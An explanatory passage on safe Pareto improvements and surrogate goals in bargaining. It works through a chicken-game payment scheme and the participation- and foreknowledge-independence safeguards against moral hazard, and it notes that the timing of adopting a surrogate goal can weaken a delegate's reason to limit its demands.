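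The players can agree to write down "dare" or "swerve" and then follow a plan that depends on what they wrote. If the first writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. The plan moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, and 3 becomes 4. Halving the gaps between payoffs doesn't change a player's best response to either choice by the rival, so the payments give neither player a new reason to dare. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, in randomly generated games, safe improvements were larger and considerably more common with payments than with earlier methods.

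Even if the payments don't reward aggression, parties may make higher demands because they expect a failure to do less harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. One safeguard it considers is participation independence, which means that a party makes the same demand whether or not its rival joins the scheme. Another is foreknowledge independence, which means that a party makes the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the rival wouldn't join.

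A party can meet the first standard without meeting the second. Suppose B demands 60 per cent of X whether or not A joins, but would have demanded only 50 if it had known that A would stay out. A loses nothing by joining. But if A stays out and insists on half, B's higher demand leads to a real fight, which the scheme was supposed to prevent.

The order of events may therefore matter as much as the payments. A delegate has less reason to limit its demands if it sets them before adopting a surrogate goal, because it knows that the threats they provoke will target something it doesn't yet care about.
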